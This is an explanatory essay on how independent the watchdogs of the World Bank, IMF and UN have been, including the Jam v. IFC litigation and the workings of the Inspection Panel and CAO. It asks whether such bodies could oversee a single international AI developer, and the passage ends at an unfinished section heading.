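# Watchdogs inside international organizations: how independent they have been, and whether one could oversee a single AI developer

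## Why do international organizations have watchdogs of their own?

States founded the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations by treaty at the end of the Second World War. The World Bank finances roads and power plants, the IMF lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, and the United Nations sends out peacekeepers and relief workers. Because nearly every country is a member, no single country's courts or auditors have ordinary authority over them. The organizations have instead created their own bodies, called watchdogs, to hear complaints, judge whether policies worked, investigate misconduct and check the accounts.

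How well these watchdogs work also matters to the debate about artificial intelligence. One proposal for controlling the most advanced AI is to let only a single international organization develop it. Such an organization (a "single AI developer") would have no competitors to compare it with and perhaps no court above it, so much would depend on whether anyone inside could check it. No such organization exists, so the closest evidence comes from the World Bank, the IMF and the UN.

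### Who governs an international organization

Member states own the World Bank and the IMF much as shareholders own a company. Each pays in capital, and its votes depend mainly on how much it pays. The United States, the largest shareholder, holds roughly a sixth of the votes at each organization. Amending either founding treaty requires 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block an amendment alone.

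A board of about 25 executive directors, who work full time in Washington, provides day-to-day direction. Each of the largest members has its own director. The others form groups, and each group elects one director, who casts all of its votes as a block. The board approves loans, policies and the yearly budget. The World Bank's directors also sit as the board of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that finances private companies.

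Management carries out what the board approves. It consists of the head of the organization (a president at the World Bank, a managing director at the IMF) and the staff who run its operations. The board and management are less separate than their formal roles suggest, because the head of the organization chairs the board's meetings and directors depend on the staff for most of what they know about a project when they vote on it.

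The UN has no shares, and each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which approves the budget and is the closest thing the UN has to a board. Some states also have influence beyond their vote. The largest contributors can pay late, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, the head of UN management.

A person harmed by a project has little say in any of this. She can complain to her government, but it may have wanted the project, and the director representing it may hold only a few percent of the votes.

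### What immunity leaves to people who are harmed

She could take a company or a town council to court. She mostly cannot do this to an international organization, because immunity, a legal protection, keeps most claims against these organizations out of national courts. The IFC gave serious reasons for immunity before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). It argued that a lawsuit in one member's courts lets that member second-guess what all the members decided together, and that damages make the organization's work more expensive and harder. These arguments are much weaker when the reviewer is a body that belongs to all the members instead of one country's courts, which is one reason to have watchdogs.

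*Jam* is the best-known attempt to get past immunity, though it did not end as seemed likely after the 2019 ruling. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat, India. The loan agreement required the borrower, Coastal Gujarat Power Limited, to follow an environmental and social plan, and allowed the IFC to withdraw its support if the company did not. EarthRights International, which represented the plaintiffs, gives their side of what followed in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al v. IFC*: hot water from the cooling system reduced the fish catch, salt water got into wells, and coal dust settled on crops and on fish laid out to dry.

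An association of fishworkers complained in 2011 to the IFC's own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). Two years later the CAO found that the IFC had not properly considered the risks to fishing communities before lending the money, or properly supervised the project afterwards. The IFC rejected most of the findings. In January 2015 the CAO reported that the IFC was still out of compliance, and in April a group of fishermen, farmers and a village sued in Washington, where the IFC has its headquarters. They could not have sued in India because the IFC is immune there too, according to a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019).

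The IFC claimed absolute immunity. According to EarthRights International, it also argued that the plaintiffs did not need a court because the CAO gave them "an alternative means of recourse." The IFC was relying in court on a watchdog whose findings it had largely rejected. Groups that had helped other communities through the CAO process filed statements in reply, arguing mainly that the CAO could not compel the IFC to do anything.

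The legal question was whether international organizations still have the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945, or only the more limited immunity that governments have now. An American statute of 1945, the International Organizations Immunities Act, gives these organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. At the time, foreign governments had almost complete immunity. In 1952 the State Department adopted a more limited rule, under which a foreign government is immune for its sovereign acts but not for its commercial ones, and in 1976 Congress made that rule law.

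The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the organizations' immunity had shrunk. Chief Justice Roberts argued mainly from the wording. A law that gives one group the "same" right as another normally keeps the two rights equal over time, and a law that refers to a general subject adopts the rules on that subject as they stand when a dispute arises. Justice Breyer, who dissented, found the wording inconclusive and relied on the law's purpose. In his view, Congress had wanted to honor its commitments to the new organizations and help them function in the United States. He also worried that organizations like the IFC, whose core work is arguably commercial, would lose protection for their main activities.

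The majority called such fears inflated, and its reasons show how limited its ruling was. The statute sets only a default, which an organization's founding charter can replace. The IMF's charter and the UN's convention on privileges and immunities both replace it with full immunity unless the organization waives it. Plaintiffs suing an organization without such a clause must still show that their suit is "based upon" commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The US government's lawyer had told the justices that he seriously doubted this suit would qualify.

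It did not. In February 2020 the trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the relevant conduct took place in India. The plaintiffs then offered evidence that IFC staff had made the decisions in Washington, but in August he ruled that this made no difference. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Budha Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2021). To identify the core of the complaint, the court relied on an earlier case about a traveler who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. There was nothing wrong with the sale of the pass by itself. The court reasoned that there would likewise have been nothing wrong with paying out the loan if the plant had not gone on to cause harm in India.

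The plaintiffs also argued that the IFC's own charter allows people to sue it. The appeal judges were bound by earlier rulings in their circuit, which EarthRights International says recognize a waiver of immunity only where the lawsuit would further the organization's own goals. The Supreme Court declined to take the case again on April 25, 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. After seven years of litigation, no court had ruled on whether the IFC was responsible for the damage.

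The appeal judges said they were deciding only this complaint, but their reasoning will shut out many of the people harmed by development banks' projects, because these banks work abroad almost by definition. Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC* describes a suit against the World Bank over a dam in China that failed in the same way. It also describes a suit against the World Health Organization over its response to COVID-19, which failed partly because the alleged misconduct took place outside the United States.

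*Jam* did not change the UN's immunity, which rests on the UN's own convention. In 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed a lawsuit by foreign nationals against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and some of its officials. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had knowingly helped Hamas carry out the attack of October 7, 2023. The Trump administration argued that the convention did not cover the agency. The court disagreed and held the agency absolutely immune, as the law firm Debevoise reported in *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025). It found the officials immune as well, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said they would appeal, the Associated Press wrote in *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas'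 deadly attack on Israel* (2025).

According to the *Jam v. International Finance Corp* case note, immunity without any other remedy leaves an accountability gap, in which injured people get nothing and the organization has too little reason to regulate itself. The note's example is a devastating cholera epidemic in Haiti, which it associates with poor sanitation among UN peacekeepers. Governments have long known about the gap and have sometimes bargained over it. In a footnote, the Supreme Court cites a 1992 State Department letter about the Organization of American States. The United States gave that organization full immunity in exchange for a promise to provide other ways of settling disputes. A watchdog that hears complaints can be part of such a bargain.

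A small risk of lawsuits may make organizations take the bargain more seriously, as some of the outside parties who filed briefs in *Jam* argued. In October 2019, eight months after the ruling, a committee of the World Bank Group's board commissioned an external review of how the IFC answers for environmental and social harm. The 2020 review found the IFC's approach to remedy inadequate in numerous respects, according to EarthRights International's summary. The timing is only weak evidence that the ruling prompted the review, and the CAO had by then been criticizing the IFC over Mundra for six years.

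The founders of a new organization would have to decide, when they wrote its charter, how much immunity from courts to give it. A single AI developer would have secrets to protect and members who distrust one another's courts, so the founders would probably give it full immunity. Its watchdogs would then be solely responsible for holding it to account.

### Four kinds of watchdog

Existing watchdogs differ in what sets them to work and in what they look at. They differ much less in what they can order.

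| Kind of watchdog | What starts its work | What it examines | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint mechanism, such as the CAO or the World Bank Inspection Panel | A complaint from people who say that a project harmed them | Whether the organization followed its own policies (a compliance review) | Nothing. Management replies with a list of steps, the management action plan, which the board normally approves |
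| Evaluation office, such as the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office | Its own program of studies | Whether a policy or program worked | Nothing. It makes recommendations |
| Internal oversight office, such as the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services | An audit plan, a tip or a request | Waste, fraud and misconduct inside the organization | Usually nothing. It can recommend discipline, and management decides |
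| External auditor, such as the UN Board of Auditors | The calendar, since the accounts close every year | Whether the accounts are accurate, and sometimes how well the organization performs | Nothing. It can withhold a clean opinion on the accounts |

Of the four types of watchdog, complaint mechanisms are the only one designed for outsiders. They are also the newest, dating from 1993, when the World Bank's board set up the Inspection Panel. They measure conduct against the organization's own rules, so if the rules permit something harmful, a compliance review will find nothing wrong. An evaluation office can conclude that the rules themselves were a mistake, though often years after the event. Internal oversight offices handle investigations of individual staff. External auditors have the advantage of a career outside the organization. At the UN, they come from supreme audit institutions,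 the national audit offices of member states.

A decision can get past all four. If it breaks no rule, harms nobody who is in a position to complain, involves no fraud and appears correctly in the accounts, only an evaluation office has any reason to look at it, and the consequences may have arrived before it does. A bank can tolerate this gap because most bad loans do limited damage, but the gap would be more worrying in an organization whose mistakes could not be undone.

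Watchdogs have little power to give orders, so their influence depends on others, such as a board that insists on an answer, a newspaper, or a parliament that approves the funding. It therefore matters who can stop a watchdog from reaching them.

### Six parts of independence

Nearly every watchdog has the word "independent" in its name or mandate, so the word alone is little help in judging how independent a watchdog is. It is more useful to ask six separate questions about a watchdog and, for each one, whether the people it examines control the answer.

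1. **Who appoints and removes the head?** A head whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to please whoever renews it. A single long term helps, and so does a ban on taking another job in the organization afterwards.
2. **Who sets the budget?** A cut can end an investigation without anyone having to argue that it should end.
3. **Who chooses the cases?** A watchdog that needs permission to open an investigation may never get to the ones that matter most.
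4. **What may the watchdog see?** If staff can withhold documents or refuse interviews, the findings will cover whatever the staff were content to show.
5. **Who may publish?** A report that only the board has read puts no pressure on the board.
6. **Who decides what follows a finding?** Somebody has to say whether the finding stands, whether the organization changes course and whether anyone receives compensation. If that somebody approved the project, they are judging their own decision.

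The answers can't simply be added into a score, because poor access to documents can undermine a watchdog's other strengths, while a modest budget may do little damage if the watchdog is free to choose its cases.

Each question also has to be asked about both management and the member states, because a watchdog can be independent of the first but not the second. Organizations usually protect a watchdog from management by placing it under the board, whose directors appoint its head, approve its budget and receive its reports. This works reasonably well against a president who wants to bury a report. But the directors represent governments, which have interests of their own and are the only authority above the board. In the Mundra case the board had itself approved the loan, so a finding that the IFC had lent carelessly also reflected on the directors. A borrowing government may want its power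 plant finished, and other governments may fear that a strict ruling will later apply to their own projects.

Independence from member states would require more, such as a head whom outsiders appoint or funding that no government can withhold. Governments reasonably object that they pay for the organization and answer for it at home, and that a watchdog no government can restrain may end up answering to nobody. This objection is strongest against the sixth part, because a watchdog that could decide for itself what consequences its findings have would be close to a court.

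An invented case shows how much can depend on that part alone. A regional bank finances dams. Five retired judges choose its inspector for a single seven-year term, and only they can dismiss her. Her office receives a fixed share of the bank's income. She investigates the complaints she thinks are serious, reads any file she asks for, and publishes without clearance. She finds that a reservoir flooded a village because bank staff skipped a survey that the bank's policies required. But under the bank's rules, a finding takes effect only when the board adopts it. The directors, who approved the dam, vote against adoption, so the villagers get only a report. The IFC's board actually rejected findings of its own watchdog in 2026.

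## How did the World Bank Inspection Panel work, and what did it achieve?

The IFC's watchdog was modeled on the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints about projects that the Bank finances for governments. The Panel investigates only the Bank, not the borrowing government. It is the oldest complaint mechanism at any international organization, so there is more evidence about it than about any other.

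### A dam on the Narmada River

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River and the canals that would carry its water. The reservoir would flood the homes of more than 100,000 people, many of whom belonged to tribal communities and had no formal title to their land. A protest movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan ("Save the Narmada Movement"), organized marches and hunger strikes, and its allies abroad took the villagers' case to the rich countries that provided much of the Bank's money.

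In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review of the project. Morse's commission reported in June 1992 that India could not properly resettle everyone under the existing conditions, that nobody had properly studied the environmental effects, and that the Bank should step back. In October the board voted to continue, provided that India met certain targets. The directors for the United States, Japan and Germany opposed the decision. In March 1993, shortly before the deadline for the targets, India gave up the rest of the loan.

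Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice president, had meanwhile shown that the problem went well beyond one dam. His internal review of 1992 rated 37.5 percent of the projects completed in 1991 as unsatisfactory, up from 15 percent ten years earlier. He blamed an "approval culture," in which staff advanced their careers by getting the board to approve loans and had much less reason to care how the projects turned out.

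Campaigners used both reports in the US Congress, which had to authorize the American contribution to the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the Bank that lends to the poorest countries. Barney Frank, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, made clear that the money depended on the Bank publishing more of its documents and accepting an independent body to hear complaints. The board created the Panel on September 22, 1993.

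Dustin Schäfer of Urgewald, a German campaign group, describes the Panel in Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) as a political concession that devastated communities extracted from the Bank. That is broadly right, but the communities needed the legislature of the Bank's largest shareholder, the US Congress, to force the concession, because the Bank's directors had just read a damning independent report and continued lending.

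They also gave the Panel a narrower job than Morse's commission had. The commission could judge the whole project and advise the Bank to pull back from it. The Panel reports on whether the Bank seriously failed to follow its own policies, and whether the failure harmed the people who complained.

### Who sits on the Panel

The Panel has three members, each from a different country. A March 2025 resolution restates the rules for them, most of which date from 1993 (World Bank, 2025). Each member serves a single five-year term and can never work for the World Bank Group afterwards. Anyone who has worked there, including as a consultant, an executive director or an executive director's adviser, must wait two years after leaving before joining the Panel. Only the board can remove a member, and only for cause.

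These rules leave members little to gain from pleasing management. The selection process is weaker, because the Bank's president nominates the members and also leads the staff they will investigate. But he must consult the directors first, and they make the appointments.

The members elect a chair from among themselves each year. According to the Inspection Panel, the chair works full time in Washington while the other two normally work part time, and the Panel hires outside experts for its investigations. Members may question any staff who have relevant information and may see all pertinent records. But they must ask the Bank's own lawyers for advice on the Bank's rights and obligations in a case, and they need the borrowing government's consent to inspect anything in its territory. The directors promised the Panel sufficient funding but not a fixed share of the Bank's income.

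### Following one complaint

Suppose contractors building a road with World Bank money block a stream, and ten families downstream lose their crops. The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) set a deadline for nearly every step that follows.

To request an investigation, at least two people must complain to the Panel together. They can write in their own language and ask the Panel to keep their names secret. They don't have to know which policy the Bank broke, but they must show that someone has already raised the problem with Bank staff and that they were not satisfied with the answer.

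**Registration.** The Panel has 15 business days to register the complaint, reject it or ask for more information. It checks that the Bank is financing the road, that the road could plausibly have caused the harm, and that the complaint is not about procurement (the award of contracts for goods and works). It also checks that the complaint met the deadline, which is 15 months after the loan closes for projects the board has approved since September 2020.

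**Management's response.** Management then has 21 business days to reply. It can present evidence that it followed the policies, admit serious failures and say how it will correct them, or attribute failures to the borrower or other outside causes.

**Eligibility.** The Panel has another 21 business days to decide whether to recommend an investigation, and it normally visits the area during this time. It can recommend against investigating a complaint that meets every formal requirement if it thinks the remedies management has offered may be adequate, taking into account the families' view of them. At this stage, the Panel is not allowed to say whether the Bank broke its rules.

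The Board's directors authorize the recommendation by not objecting to it, currently within ten business days. Any director can call a discussion, but only about technical questions, such as whether the families really live in the borrowing country.

Before the Panel begins its investigation, a separate office, the Dispute Resolution Service, offers the families and the government a mediator. They have up to 30 business days to accept. Mediation can last a year, or eighteen months if both sides agree to extend it. If they sign an agreement, the Panel closes the case, except for any eligible issues the agreement left out, and nobody rules on whether the Bank was at fault.

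If there is no agreement, the Panel publishes an investigation plan within six weeks and tries to finish the investigation within six months after that. Construction can continue throughout, because the Panel has no authority to delay or stop a project. If it comes across imminent or irreversible harm, it can alert the board and senior management at once.

**Action plan.** The report goes to the board and the president. Management has six weeks to propose an action plan and must consult the families while preparing it. To make that consultation meaningful, the families receive the table of findings. If they sign a confidentiality agreement, they may also read the whole report at the Bank's office in their country over two consecutive working days, but they may not copy or photograph anything. This is not much time for farmers to absorb a technical report, particularly if they have to travel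 to the capital to read it. The board then meets to decide on the plan, and the Bank publishes the report and the plan within two weeks.

Without mediation, the process takes a little over 13 months from the complaint to the delivery of the action plan to the board, if every step takes the maximum time allowed. A mediation that runs to its limit and fails would add a year and a half, by which time the road may well be open to traffic.

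The Panel has little say in the remedy. It can tell the board whether management consulted the families adequately, but under the 2025 resolution the directors may not ask for its view on the rest of the plan. It also does not recommend remedies in its own report. The complaint mechanisms of other development banks do, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). Two experts wrote the draft after the boards appointed them to study a possible merger of the Group's complaint bodies.

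**Verification.** Management monitors its own plan and reports on progress. Since 2020 the board has also been able to ask the Panel or the Bank's internal auditors to check, which the resolution justifies as "an additional reassurance tool for avoiding reputational risks." To decide whether to recommend a check, the Panel answers eight yes-or-no questions:

- Do people need urgent redress?
- Could the harm recur in this project?
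- Could it recur in other projects?
- Does the plan deal with vulnerable groups?
- Does the project affect large numbers of people?
- Is the case unusually complex?
- Are the issues new, with much to learn from them?
- Is there a risk of retaliation?

The Panel recommends a check with a site visit if there are six or more yes answers, a check on paper if there are three to five, and no check if there are two or fewer.

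The scoring favors big and unusual cases. If the ten families belong to an indigenous community and urgently need water, their case gets two yeses. If the contractor has since left and nobody is threatening them, it may get no more, and the Panel would not recommend verifying that the water came back. The board can order an early verification in exceptionally grave cases. Even a full verification checks only whether management took the steps it listed, so a badly designed plan can pass.

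### The first complaint, and the refusals that followed

Board authorization is now one of the quickest steps, but in the 1990s it was where the Panel met the most resistance.

The Panel's first case, which began with a complaint in October 1994, went well. It concerned Arun III, a 201-megawatt hydroelectric plant that Nepal planned to build in a remote Himalayan valley for about $1 billion, with IDA as one of the lenders. The complainants, who were Nepali citizens, argued that the Bank had never seriously compared the dam with a series of smaller plants, had withheld information, and had neglected the people who lived along the planned access road. In February 1995 the board authorized an investigation of how the Bank had handled environmental assessment, resettlement and indigenous peoples. The Panel reported in June that the Bank had fallen short of its policies, and questioned whether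 Nepal could carry out the protective measures the project needed. In August the Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew the Bank's support, saying that the risks for Nepal were too great.

The Panel deserves some of the credit for this, but conditions were unusually favorable. The board had not yet approved the loan, so nobody had to reverse a decision or recover money. Wolfensohn had arrived only in June, had no stake in his predecessors' plans, and ordered a further review before deciding. The outcome also bound only the Bank, and an Indian state-owned company later began building a 900-megawatt plant on the same river under the same name.

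The next complaints concerned loans the Bank had already made to large borrowers. In 1996 the board declined to authorize an investigation of a land and forest project in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. In 1997, after a close vote, it rejected an investigation into the resettlement of families displaced by Brazil's Itaparica dam. That year the Panel also wanted to investigate coal-fired power plants at Singrauli in India. The board agreed but limited the Panel to studying documents in Washington.

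The refusals followed a pattern. Under the 1993 rules, the directors could debate the merits of a complaint before anyone had investigated it. When the Panel recommended an investigation, management and the borrowing government would give the board a plan to fix the problems, and directors from borrowing countries would argue that an investigation was no longer necessary. These plans sometimes offered people more than they would otherwise have got. But nobody had established what the Bank had done wrong, so there were no findings to judge the plans against.

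The board ended this practice in April 1999 by clarifying the rules. The main provisions of that clarification remain in the World Bank's consolidated resolution (2020) and in the 2025 text. If the Panel recommends an investigation, the directors authorize it "without making a judgment on the merits" and may discuss only the technical criteria. Management must send its response to the Panel and may not communicate with the board about the complaint outside the prescribed steps.

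In return, borrowing governments got limits on the Panel's work. The Panel has to keep a low profile in their countries and avoid appearing to investigate them. It measures harm against what would have happened without the project, so a family that never got a well the Bank had promised does not count as harmed. The clarification also kept the Panel from monitoring action plans. In effect, the directors gave up their influence over whether an investigation took place but kept it over what came afterwards. After 1999, authorization became largely routine, and arguments about the Panel shifted towards eligibility and remedy.

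### A resettlement plan in Qinghai

A difficult case tested the new rules within weeks. China wanted the Bank to help pay for moving about 58,000 poor farmers from the crowded eastern part of Qinghai province to Dulan county, further west. Tibetan and Mongolian herders already lived there, and the newcomers would mostly belong to other ethnic groups. The move was part of the China Western Poverty Reduction Project, for which China sought $160 million. The International Campaign for Tibet, a Washington-based group, complained to the Panel in June 1999. It argued that the settlement would harm the herders and that they could not safely complain themselves.

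The board approved the project that month even though the United States and Germany, two major shareholders, voted against it. As a compromise, the board held back the money for Qinghai until the Panel had looked into the matter. The rules allow a representative from outside the country only in exceptional cases and with the board's agreement, so it was unclear whether a foreign group could speak for people in Dulan. The directors avoided ruling on that question by using their own power to order an investigation.

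In the spring of 2000 the Panel reported that management had broken most of the policies under review. The project would convert a large area of dry grassland to irrigated farming and move tens of thousands of people, but staff had put it in a category that required only a limited environmental assessment. Staff had also consulted local people in ways that did not let them speak freely, and the Panel's team met villagers who were afraid to talk. Some staff defended the preparation by arguing that things were done differently in China. The Panel replied, in effect, that the Bank's policies would mean little if they changed to suit each borrower's political system.

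Management offered to do more studies and then return to the board for approval, but several major shareholders rejected this when the directors met in July 2000. China refused further conditions. It withdrew its request for the Qinghai money and said it would pay for the resettlement itself.

In the Qinghai case, the Panel quickly produced a blunt report on a project that one of the Bank's biggest borrowers badly wanted. This is weaker evidence that the Panel can stand up to a powerful member than it is often taken to be, because the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, was on the complainants' side before the investigation began. It shows little about what would happen if the Panel found against a project the United States wanted. The herders may not have gained much either, since the Bank's safeguards, however badly they had been applied, no longer covered the project.

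### A national park in Tanzania

In 2017 the board approved $150 million for REGROW, a project to develop tourism in the national parks of southern Tanzania. In 2023 villagers from around Ruaha National Park complained to the Panel with the help of the Oakland Institute, an American research and campaign group. They alleged that park rangers had killed and raped people and seized cattle, and that the government was forcing villagers off their land to enlarge the park.

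The board authorized an investigation in November 2023. In April 2024, before the Panel had finished, management suspended payments to the project. That November, Tanzania asked the Bank to cancel the remaining money. The Panel found serious failures in how the Bank had prepared and supervised the project, and the board approved an action plan in April 2025. The Oakland Institute condemned the plan because it offered help with livelihoods instead of the compensation villagers wanted for their losses.

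The Panel had no power to suspend funding. An open investigation probably made it harder for management to keep paying, but campaigners and journalists were pressing the Bank at the same time, and it is hard to separate their effects. Suspension could also make it harder for the Bank to arrange a remedy for the villagers, because a government that has given up its loan has less reason to agree to the parts of an action plan that need its cooperation. This may be one reason why managers hesitate to use suspension, the Bank's strongest sanction.

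### The reforms of 2018 to 2025

By the time of REGROW, the board had revised the 1999 settlement. It reviewed the Panel's powers from 2017 to 2020, made the main decisions in October 2018 and March 2020, and put them into effect through resolutions in September 2020. The reform gave people more time to complain. Under the older rule, the Panel had to turn them away once the loan had closed or the Bank had paid out 95 percent of it, but a reservoir may fill, or a factory start to pollute, only after most of the money has been paid out. The reform also let complainants see the findings before management finished its action plan, and it introduced the verification and mediation that the ten families would later encounter.

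To run the new system, the board placed the Panel and the mediators inside a new body, the World Bank Accountability Mechanism, under the Accountability Mechanism Secretary. Until then, the Panel had been a self-contained body that answered only to the board. In 2024 a team of outside reviewers commissioned by the board examined how the new system was working. According to the World Bank Group Task Force, they recommended clearer and simpler admissibility rules. They also criticized the order of the steps, because a person who wants mediation must first ask for an investigation, persuade the Panel to recommend one and wait for the board to authorize it.

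In January 2025 the board decided to abolish the layer above the Panel. A resolution in March 2025 made the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service parallel bodies that each report directly to the board, with a jointly supervised executive secretary to handle their administration. The board changed little about access. The admissibility rules stayed as complicated as before, and people who want mediation still have to ask for an investigation first.

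### What came of the complaints

By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, 52 of them from Africa, about projects in 56 countries, according to Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter in IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*. Both are law professors who helped set up the Panel. The undated charts in the Inspection Panel's *Cases Receipt* show 192 complaints from 58 countries, of which the Panel registered 133 and investigated 43. The two totals probably differ because of the date or the counting method. On either total, the Panel has investigated fewer than one complaint in four.

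That share seems to have fallen. At the Panel's 25-year mark, Devex's opinion piece *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank* put the totals at 128 complaints and 36 investigations, including one still in progress. The next sixty or so complaints have therefore added only about seven investigations. Some recent complaints are still pending, and others have gone to mediation, though the mediators have had few cases since they started in 2021. The Panel receives few complaints in any case. In fiscal year 2025 it processed eight new ones and registered six, according to its *News & Visuals*.

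It is much harder to say how many people received a remedy. The Panel's charts sort complaints by region, sector, policy and type of complainant, but none shows how many people got land, money or repairs. Since April 2016, management has reported to the board twice a year on action plans still under way. The Inspection Panel (2026) publishes these reports, the latest dated December 31, 2025. But management writes them about the progress of its own actions, so a report can list a house as rebuilt even if the owner disagrees.

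The task force tried to fill the gap with interviews, and concluded that in numerous cases a finding against the Bank had led management to act, and that several investigations had improved how the Bank handles environmental and social risks. Bradlow and Hunter describe a success in Uganda, where road building had put women and children at risk. The Bank canceled its funding for the road in 2015 after reports that construction workers had sexually abused girls, and it later tightened its rules on such abuse across all its projects. But one complainant told the task force that the action plan that followed a full investigation had not resolved the problems that mattered most to the community. The task force says civil society groups often make this criticism.

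The task force's evidence is thin, as it partly acknowledges. The assessment was qualitative and drew on the members' earlier experience with these mechanisms. They looked closely at only two recent Panel investigations, of a road in the Santa Cruz region of Bolivia and a coastal protection project in Togo. Management was still carrying out its action plan in both cases, and the Panel was verifying it only in Togo. I would trust the task force more on the quality of the Panel's work than on how many people ended up better off, since complainants and Bank staff agreed that investigations were generally fair.

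### Is the Panel too hard to reach?

Most people harmed by a project never file a complaint. The Bank does not require its borrowers to tell anyone that the Panel exists, and villagers may not know that the Bank is paying for a nearby road. Those who do find out face several offices with similar purposes. Complainants in the Bolivian and Togolese cases were unsure how the Bank's Grievance Redress Service, which is part of management, differed from the independent bodies.

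Critics add that the rules keep out many who do apply. The task force largely agrees. It found the Panel's criteria more complex and restrictive than those of comparable banks, and its caseload low for the number of projects the World Bank finances.

The Panel replies that it is a mechanism of "last resort" and that people should try the alternatives first. If it stopped requiring complainants to go to management beforehand, it says, it might be overwhelmed by the hundreds of complaints a year that the Grievance Redress Service now handles. The task force rejected this argument. It pointed out that complainants may abandon other channels whenever they like, and that most comparable mechanisms no longer treat an investigation as a last resort. It also took the Grievance Redress Service's large caseload as a sign that people are willing to use that service and would keep using it if the Panel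 became easier to reach.

There is a good argument for requiring people to speak to management first, because a project manager can unblock a stream in a week, while an investigation takes a year. But the Panel's procedures require only that management has had a reasonable opportunity to respond, which is much less demanding than having to exhaust every alternative. Other banks' experience also suggests that a flood of complaints is unlikely. The task force collected figures from four of them, and all but one of the mechanisms below had more open cases than the Panel and less money.

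| Complaint mechanism | Budget, fiscal year 2026 | Open cases | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | $5.36 million | 10 | 10, plus 2 shared with the mediators |
| Asian Development Bank, compliance review only | $2.4 million | 9 | 5 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | $4.4 million | 22, of which 17 in monitoring | 14 |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | $3.3 million | 31, of which 9 in monitoring | 15 |
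| African Development Bank | $0.9 million | 24, of which 12 in monitoring | 10 |

The closest comparison is with the Asian Development Bank, because its figures leave out mediation, as the Panel's do. The Panel spends about $536,000 per open case, and its Asian counterpart spends about $267,000. The task force warned against relying on per-case figures, since cases differ in difficulty and a bank that works worldwide pays more for travel and interpreters. A lack of money does not seem to keep the Panel's caseload down, since it spent on average 10 to 15 percent less than its budget between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

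The Panel has sometimes read its rules broadly. In one recent case it accepted a cross-border complaint, although the rules require complainants to be in the borrowing country. In another it proceeded although the complainants had not contacted management in the required time. Management objected both times, and the disputes reached the board. The task force notes that the board has the authority to tell the Panel how to interpret its mandate, and has used it. The 1999 clarification stopped the directors from arguing about whether a complaint has merit. They can still argue about whether it is eligible, and they have the final say on what the eligibility rules mean, so an ambiguous rule gives the board back some of the control it gave up in 1999.

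The directors will soon have to decide on these rules again. The World Bank (2026) announced that in June 2026 the directors approved the merger of the Panel with the Group's other complaint bodies. The Panel continues under its existing rules while the board oversees the writing of new ones.

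## What happened when a World Bank Group board overruled its watchdog?

People who say that an IFC project harmed them can complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), created in 1999, but not to the Inspection Panel. The CAO also covers the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the arm of the World Bank Group that insures investors against political risks such as war or expropriation.

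On June 23, 2026, the IFC's board rejected the CAO's finding that the IFC had broken its own policies when it financed microfinance lenders in Cambodia. Bank Information Center, a campaign group, called the decision unprecedented in its *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026).

### How the CAO differs from the Panel

Unlike the Panel, the CAO decides for itself whether to investigate, recommends remedies and routinely monitors the management action plan. It can also open an investigation without a complaint. The CAO is easier to reach because its eligibility rules are simpler and complainants can try mediation without first asking for an investigation.

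Its limits are similar to the Panel's. It cannot judge whether the IFC's environmental and social policies are good enough, or order the IFC to do anything.

Since a new policy in 2021, the CAO has reported to the boards of the IFC and MIGA instead of the World Bank Group's president. This made it more independent of management but gave the directors more control over it. The policy also allowed management to ask the board to reverse a CAO decision to investigate.

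The World Bank Group Task Force found that the CAO generally worked well, although its investigations were slow. In surveys covering 23 mediation cases between 2017 and 2024, companies and community members both rated their satisfaction at roughly 7 to 8 out of 10. The CAO's relations with IFC management were worse, and the two often disagreed about findings, remedies and the CAO's advisory reports. The task force thought some of this conflict was unavoidable between an overseer and the people it oversees.

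### Earlier disputes

The IFC rejected most of the CAO's findings about the Mundra power plant, but the findings still stood, and the fishing communities could keep citing them.

The dispute over Bridge International Academies was about how well the IFC cooperated with the CAO. Bridge ran low-cost private schools in Africa with money from the IFC. In September 2020 the CAO opened an investigation on its own initiative, and the allegations it examined included child sexual abuse. In 2023 the news site the Intercept alleged that IFC management had interfered, according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer looked into the matter and found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" the CAO, but concluded that the IFC could have cooperated faster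 and more rigorously.

Freshfields cleared management of the most serious charge. But slow cooperation does much the same damage to a watchdog that depends on managers for its documents, whether or not anyone intends it. The IFC had also sold its stake in Bridge by the time management proposed an action plan in 2024, so it had little remaining influence over the company. The task force counts such cases among the CAO's hardest, because the IFC must then decide whether to provide a remedy without its former client's help.

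In 2025 ICIJ reported that the board had also spent more than a year holding back a CAO report on abuses at a rubber company in Liberia.

### The complaint from Cambodia

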